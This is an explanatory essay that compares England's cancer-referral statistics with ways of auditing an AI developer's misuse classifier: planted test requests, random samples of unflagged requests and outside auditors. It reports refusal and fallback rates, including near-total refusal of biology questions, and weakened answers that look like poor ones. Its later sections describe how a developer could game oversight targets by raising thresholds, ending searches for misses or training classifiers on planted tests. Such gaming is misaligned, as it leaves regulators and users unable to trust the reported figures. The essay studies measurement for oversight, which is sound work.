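| Falls | Falls | GPs have got worse at choosing, or patients are reaching hospital by another route |

England as a whole fits the first row, but lung cancer fits the last. Between 2010 and 2023, its conversion rate fell from 26.4% to 12.7% and its detection rate from 36.4% to 28.0%. Smith and colleagues point out that some areas now send patients with an abnormal chest X-ray straight to a cancer clinic, without a formal urgent referral from the GP. If the statistics no longer count those patients as urgent referrals, fewer of the most obvious cancers are included, and both rates could fall even if GPs had not got any worse.

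The two rates also allow a rough check on whether the extra referrals were worthwhile. Between 2009/10 and 2018/19, the number of recorded cancers rose by 34%. If urgent referrals and the cancers found through them had also risen by 34%, GPs would have made about 1.21 million referrals in the final year and found about 131,000 cancers. They made about 1.04 million more referrals than that and found about 33,000 more cancers. This works out at about 30 needless referrals for each extra cancer, slightly below the 32 that NICE's 3% threshold implies. Most of those 33,000 patients would eventually have been diagnosed by another route, so the benefit to them was an earlier diagnosis.

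The true detection rate is probably lower than the published one. The published rate comes from a database of patients whom the NHS offered treatment, and a study of bowel, lung and ovarian cancer found that the database included only about 80% of patients. The missing patients were more likely to be very young or very old, to have other illnesses and to have reached hospital as an emergency. If none of them had come through urgent referral, a published rate of 52% would mean a true rate of about 42%.

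### From two weeks to 28 days

The old target was an appointment with a specialist within two weeks, and hospitals met it for 92% of patients in 2018/19. But a hospital could meet the target for a patient who saw a specialist on the thirteenth day and then waited months for a scan.

England changed its official targets in October 2023. Under the Faster Diagnosis Standard, hospitals should tell patients within 28 days of an urgent referral whether they have cancer. The target was 75% of patients at first and rose to 80% in April 2026. Hospitals achieved 79.0% in June, according to NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times, June 2026* (2026). Over the previous 12 months, they handled an average of 280,449 referrals a month under the standard, which also covers urgent referrals from screening and patients with breast symptoms.

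A separate target is for 85% of patients to begin treatment within 62 days of an urgent referral, but only 69.9% did in June 2026. An accurate referral is of limited use to the 30% who waited longer.

### Small practices and chance

National rates are precise because they cover hundreds of thousands of cancers, but the median practice has only 28 new cases a year. If every practice of that size had a true detection rate of 50%, chance alone would spread the middle four-fifths of their measured rates from about 38% to 62%. In 2013, the middle four-fifths of practices ranged from 31% to 63%.

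Abel and colleagues compare this to asking every practice to toss ten coins, since few people would blame a practice for getting only three heads. To measure the problem, they used a reliability score that runs from 0, where all the differences between practices are due to chance, to 1, where none are:

reliability = *V* / (*V* + *W*/*n*).

*V* is the true variance between practices, *W* is the variance due to chance in a single case, and *n* is the number of cases. More cases make *W*/*n* smaller and bring the score closer to 1. The usual minimum for judging quality is 0.7, and 0.9 is preferable if money depends on the result.

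| Measure | Median cases per practice in a year | Median reliability after one year | Years before half of practices reach 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent referral rate | 124 referrals | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| Conversion rate | 12 cancers | 0.54 | 2.0 |
| Detection rate | 12 cancers | 0.32 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers diagnosed as an emergency | 6 cancers | 0.24 | 7.6 |

The most reliable measure is the number of referrals, but it does not show whether GPs referred the right people. Measures that come closer to counting missed cancers are the least reliable, because those cases are rare. Abel and colleagues call all of them measures of activity rather than performance, because nobody knows what level is best practice.

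Larger areas have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Missing data and chance variation in public reporting of cancer stage* reports a median reliability of only 0.66 for the share of cancers found early in local health authorities, which typically had 691 cancers with a recorded stage. In its dashboard *Urgent suspected cancer referrals*, NHS England withholds some rates for rare cancers and small areas and bases others on three years of combined data.

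An AI service with millions of users can measure its overall fallback rate almost exactly, but confirmed misuse is much rarer. A developer that confirmed 12 cases a year among its users in toxicology could learn from each one, but a rise to 15 would not show that its classifier had got worse.

### Emergency diagnoses

NHS England combines hospital, screening and cancer registration records to work out how each patient reached a diagnosis. It assigns every cancer registered since 2006 to one of eight routes, including urgent referral, routine referral and emergency. About a fifth of patients are diagnosed in an emergency, and their survival rates are considerably lower. NICE's *Cancer: invasive cancer diagnosed via emergency routes* makes this share an official indicator, partly to prompt health services to investigate why those patients did not come earlier by another route.

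An emergency diagnosis is a warning sign, but it does not prove that a GP made a mistake. Some patients never tell a doctor about their symptoms, and some tumours cause none until they block the bowel or trigger a seizure. But in a study of 3,298 British patients with an emergency diagnosis, cited in *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)*, 41% had seen a GP at least three times in the preceding weeks and months.

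Emergency diagnoses can also reveal a problem that the other measures miss. In Mendonca and colleagues' data for 2013, practices in the poorest areas had about the same conversion and detection rates as those in the richest. Yet the odds that a patient with cancer had an emergency diagnosis were 29% higher in the poorest areas.

### Reviewing individual cases

Statistics can show that a patient's diagnosis came late, but finding out why requires reading the patient's records. GPs do this in the National Cancer Diagnosis Audit to establish what happened before each diagnosis. *National Cancer Diagnosis Audits for England 2018 versus 2014* (Swann, McPhail and colleagues, 2023) compared patients from before and after NICE's 2015 guideline to see whether the diagnostic process had changed. *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan* quotes a national audit in which 12.5% of patients waited more than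 60 days between first telling a GP about their symptoms and being referred.

Audits of this kind can also record whether a delay was avoidable. *Characterisation of adult patients with neuroendocrine neoplasms and their journey to diagnosis* reports that GPs thought 234 of 919 patients with these tumours of hormone-producing cells had an avoidable delay. The delays were about equally common before the patient saw a GP, between that visit and referral, and after referral, so an audit limited to the decision to refer would have missed most of them. Whether a delay was avoidable is a matter of opinion. A reviewer who knows that the patient had cancer may find the early symptoms more obvious than they were, and one who has made similar decisions may be too forgiving.

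British practices also use significant event analysis, in which staff meet to discuss a single case, such as a late diagnosis. They work out what happened and why, and agree on what to change. One case cannot show how common a mistake is, but it may reveal that nobody read a test result or that the patient saw five different doctors.

### Five measures for an AI service

An AI developer could use a version of each of these measures, along with the invented patients that researchers use to test GPs.

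| Cancer referral | AI service |
|---|---|
| Conversion rate | Share of flagged requests that reviewers judge harmful |
| Detection rate | Share of known misuse that the classifier had flagged |
| Emergency diagnoses | Misuse that outsiders reported first |
| Invented patients | Planted test requests |
| Results by type of cancer and practice | Results by product and user group |

The share of flagged requests that are harmful is the easiest figure to measure. The invented classifier from earlier sections flagged 100,980 of 10 million requests, and about 1% of those flagged were harmful. If reviewers read 1,000 flagged requests chosen at random, they would usually find between 4 and 16 harmful ones. This would take about 33 hours at two minutes per request, and reading more would give a more precise estimate.

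The share of misuse that the classifier flags is much easier to get wrong, because the developer learns about most misuse from the classifier itself. Suppose people send 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier catches 600. If the developer later learns about 20 of the 400 it missed, the developer knows of 620 harmful requests and can report that the classifier flagged 97% of them, even though it flagged only 60% of all 1,000.

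To avoid this mistake, the developer should count only misuse that it discovered without the classifier's help. Suppose the police, security companies and the developer's own investigators find 50 harmful requests this way, 30 of which the classifier had also flagged. That gives the correct figure of 60%, if the 50 are typical of the rest. They may not be, since investigators are more likely to find careless attackers, whom the classifier is also more likely to catch.

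Misuse that outsiders report first is the nearest equivalent to an emergency diagnosis. For example, a victim might find an AI model's instructions on an attacker's computer. The June report from Amazon's researchers was similar, although they were testing Fable, not attacking anyone. A rise in such reports may mean that the classifier is missing more misuse, or only that more people are looking for it. Each report deserves a significant event analysis, in which staff check what score the classifier gave the request, whether other accounts used the same technique, and what would have stopped it.

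Planted test requests are harmful requests that the developer or an outside tester writes and slips in among ordinary ones. The tester knows the right answer to each, so can measure the hit rate directly. Planted requests can also test the human reviewers, if the reviewers don't know which requests are planted. But they have the same weakness as the invented lung patients, because they cover only the kinds of misuse the tester has thought of.

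### Why the mix of requests matters

A developer also needs separate results for each product, because products differ in their case mix. Anthropic reports that its August biology update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The effect on total fallbacks would depend on what share of them concerned biology before the update. Suppose a chat app and a programming tool each had 1,000 fallbacks before the update, and biology fallbacks fell by 85% in both.

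| | Chat app | Programming tool |
|---|---|---|
| Biology fallbacks before | 600 | 50 |
| Biology fallbacks after | 90 | about 8 |
| Other fallbacks, before and after | 400 | 950 |
| Total after | 490 | about 958 |
| Reduction in total | 51% | 4% |

The same improvement halves the interruptions for one group of users, while the other group hardly notices it. The overall rate can also change even if the classifier stays the same. If many programmers joined the service, they would raise or lower its average fallback rate because they ask different questions.

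Published figures for Fable 5 vary widely for this reason. At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of its questions on biology and cybersecurity. All three figures can be right because they cover different mixes of requests and use different units. One session may contain dozens of requests, so the share of sessions with a fallback can be much higher than the share of requests that trigger one.

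Breaking results down by group can reveal unfairness that an average hides. England's overall detection rate was rising, but from 2016/17 a gap opened between rich and poor areas. By 2018/19, the rate, adjusted for other differences, was 50% at practices in the poorest fifth of areas and 54% at those in the richest. A developer could check whether its classifier blocks harmless requests more often when people write in their second language than when they write in their first, or when they are nurses rather than doctors. It could do this only for groups it can identify, and collecting more personal details would create a privacy problem.

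### Sampling the requests that nobody flagged

A cancer that doctors miss becomes apparent later, but misuse of AI may not. An attacker who gets a working exploit from a model has good reason to hide where it came from. Even if investigators find the exploit, they may not be able to tell whether a model helped to write it, or which one. Someone who uses a model's advice on growing a virus may fail, give up or wait for years. The developer therefore has to search for missed cases among the requests it answered.

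Simple mathematics shows how much such a search can prove. Suppose a share *p* of the unflagged requests is harmful, and reviewers read *n* of them at random. The probability that none of those *n* is harmful is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The largest *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is very small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

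*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, if reviewers read 300,000 unflagged requests and find nothing harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 such requests is harmful.

Even a rate of one in 100,000 would mean about 99 missed cases among the invented service's 9,899,020 unflagged requests. Since the classifier caught 990, its detection rate could be as low as 91%. Reading the sample at two minutes per request would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person.

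The classifier in the example missed only ten requests, a detection rate of 99%. To prove it had missed no more than ten, reviewers would have to read almost 3 million unflagged requests and find no misuse. But a sample that large would probably contain about three of the ten. When misuse is this rare, the developer can rule out a bad classifier much more easily than prove it has an excellent one.

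Stratified sampling makes the search more efficient. The developer divides the unflagged requests into groups and reads more from those likely to contain misuse. It could group them by subject, account history or classifier score. Suppose the 1% of unflagged requests with the highest scores, about 99,000, contain eight of the ten missed cases. Reviewers who read all of them would find the eight, while a random sample of the same size would probably contain none.

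To estimate the total number of missed cases, the developer multiplies the rate in each stratum by the number of requests in it and adds the results. It cannot divide the number of harmful requests by the number that reviewers read, because it chose the most suspicious requests for review.

The low-scoring stratum remains a problem. If the reviewers spend the rest of their time on 200,000 of the other 9.8 million requests and find nothing, up to 147 missed cases could still be there. These would include the best-disguised requests, which the classifier scored as plainly harmless. Reading high-scoring requests is a good way to find mistakes to learn from, but the developer still needs a large random sample of the rest to put an upper limit on how many cases it may have missed.

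### When reviewers make mistakes

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful request they read. If they recognise only a share *s* of them, the limit becomes 3 / (*n* × *s*).

| Share of harmful requests that reviewers recognise | Limit after finding none in 300,000 | Missed cases possible | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 91% |
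| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 198 | 83% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 50% |

The last row is quite possible for disguised requests, because a request that looks innocent to a classifier may also look innocent to a tired reviewer. The developer can estimate *s* by planting known harmful requests in the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers recognise all of 300 planted requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on their miss rate for requests of that kind.

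Reviewers can also mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. If they did this once per 1,000 requests, a sample of 300,000 would produce about 300 false alarms, which could outnumber the real cases many times over. A specialist should therefore check every request that the first reviewer calls harmful. A question about viruses would need a virologist, and two virologists may disagree about whether it is harmful.

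An AI model could read far more requests than people can. But a reviewing model that resembles the classifier is likely to miss the same disguised requests, so finding nothing would prove little. The developer should measure the reviewing model's *s* with planted requests too.

### Privacy

To audit 300,000 unflagged requests, reviewers would have to read private conversations that nobody had reason to suspect. Cancer registries also hold sensitive information without each patient's individual consent, but the people in them have cancer, and patients as a group benefit from better diagnosis. Almost everyone in an AI audit would be innocent and would gain little from it directly.

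Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, approved reviewers can open stored conversations that its systems have flagged. A random audit of unflagged conversations would need broader permission. The developer could reduce the intrusion by first removing names and account details and using software to discard irrelevant requests, such as recipes. But a reviewer often needs context to tell a security test from an attack, and that context identifies people. Asking for volunteers would respect users' wishes, but the developer would learn almost nothing because attackers would not volunteer.

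The sample could not include customers with zero data retention, so a low rate of misuse among other users would not show that those customers were equally safe. Deleting conversations after 30 days also prevents a developer from reviewing them the way GPs review old notes once they know the diagnosis. If police trace an attack to an account six months later, the conversation will probably be gone. A developer could keep the classifier's score and the general subject of each request for longer than the text, which would at least show whether the classifier had scored the request as suspicious.

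### What outsiders can see

Developers publish some figures about their safeguards, such as Anthropic's three headline figures for Fable. The share of sessions with a fallback resembles a GP's referral rate, the reduction in biology fallbacks resembles a change in that rate, and the share of attempts at one jailbreak that the new classifier blocked resembles a score on one set of invented patients. None of the three is a conversion rate or a detection rate for real requests. Anthropic also evaluates its safeguards in the model's system card and in a risk report.

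Users can report a mistaken flag with a button in Anthropic's apps, and software developers can use an appeal form, according to Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. But an attacker who gets a useful answer will not report that the classifier missed the request.

Outside testers can send their own questions to the public model and count how many it refuses. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would store them for 30 days, and a test is less useful once the developer has the questions. To account for the fallbacks, Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

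Testers also could not count the hidden limits on AI development that Fortune reported at Fable's launch, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary poor one.

Even a tester who could see every refusal would not know what ordinary users ask, so they could not calculate a conversion rate or look for missed misuse. In England, the body that publishes the detection rate is separate from the practices whose referrals it counts. An equivalent auditor of AI would need to choose its own random sample of requests, have its own experts label them, and plant test requests without telling the developer which they were. It could work on the developer's premises and take away only totals, so that private conversations stayed there.

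### What targets do to behaviour

The Faster Diagnosis Standard shows how an average can hide poor results for one group. Hospitals had met the 75% target in almost every month since the start of 2024 by the time *Just half of urgently referred cancer patients are being diagnosed on time* (Gunn and Lowes, 2025) gave separate figures for patients with and without cancer. Between April and June 2024, hospitals gave 75.1% of patients without cancer the all-clear within 28 days, but diagnosed only 52.3% of those with cancer in that time.

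Because only about 6% of referred patients have cancer, they barely affect the average. With these figures, the overall result is

0.06 × 52.3% + 0.94 × 75.1% = 73.7%.

If hospitals had told every patient with cancer on time, the result would have risen to only 76.6%. They could have reached the same figure by giving the all-clear on time to 78.1% of patients without cancer instead of 75.1%, which would probably have been much easier.

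This does not show that hospitals deliberately neglected patients with cancer, because one test may be enough to rule cancer out, whereas confirming it can take several. The delay also varies with the type of cancer. Of the cancers found after urgent referral, hospitals diagnosed 83.2% of testicular cancers within 28 days, but only 29% of urological cancers such as those of the prostate and kidney. Still, the target gave managers little reason to shorten the longer waits, which have got worse. Pharmacy Business' *NHS's cancer diagnosis weakening amid "systems failure"* reports an analysis by the BMJ, a medical journal, in which the share of patients with cancer who were diagnosed on time fell from 62.5% in April 2021 to 55% in late 2025. NHS England now publishes separate results for patients with and without cancer, as its *Cancer Waiting Times* page shows.

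AI developers would face similar temptations. A developer told by a regulator to reduce its fallback rate could raise the classifier's threshold and miss more misuse. A target for the conversion rate would reward a classifier that flagged only blatant requests. A target for the share of known misuse flagged would be worse, because the developer could meet it by closing the team that looks for missed cases. In the earlier example, the developer knew of 620 harmful requests and had flagged 97% of them. It could have reported 100% if it had never looked for the 20 that the classifier missed.

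Publishing several measures together makes this harder, because raising the threshold would improve the fallback rate but lower the hit rate on planted requests. The auditor would have to keep changing those requests, or the developer could train its classifier to recognise them and miss everything else. The number of misses a developer finds should not count against it, at least at first, because a developer that reports 20 may have searched harder than one that reports none.
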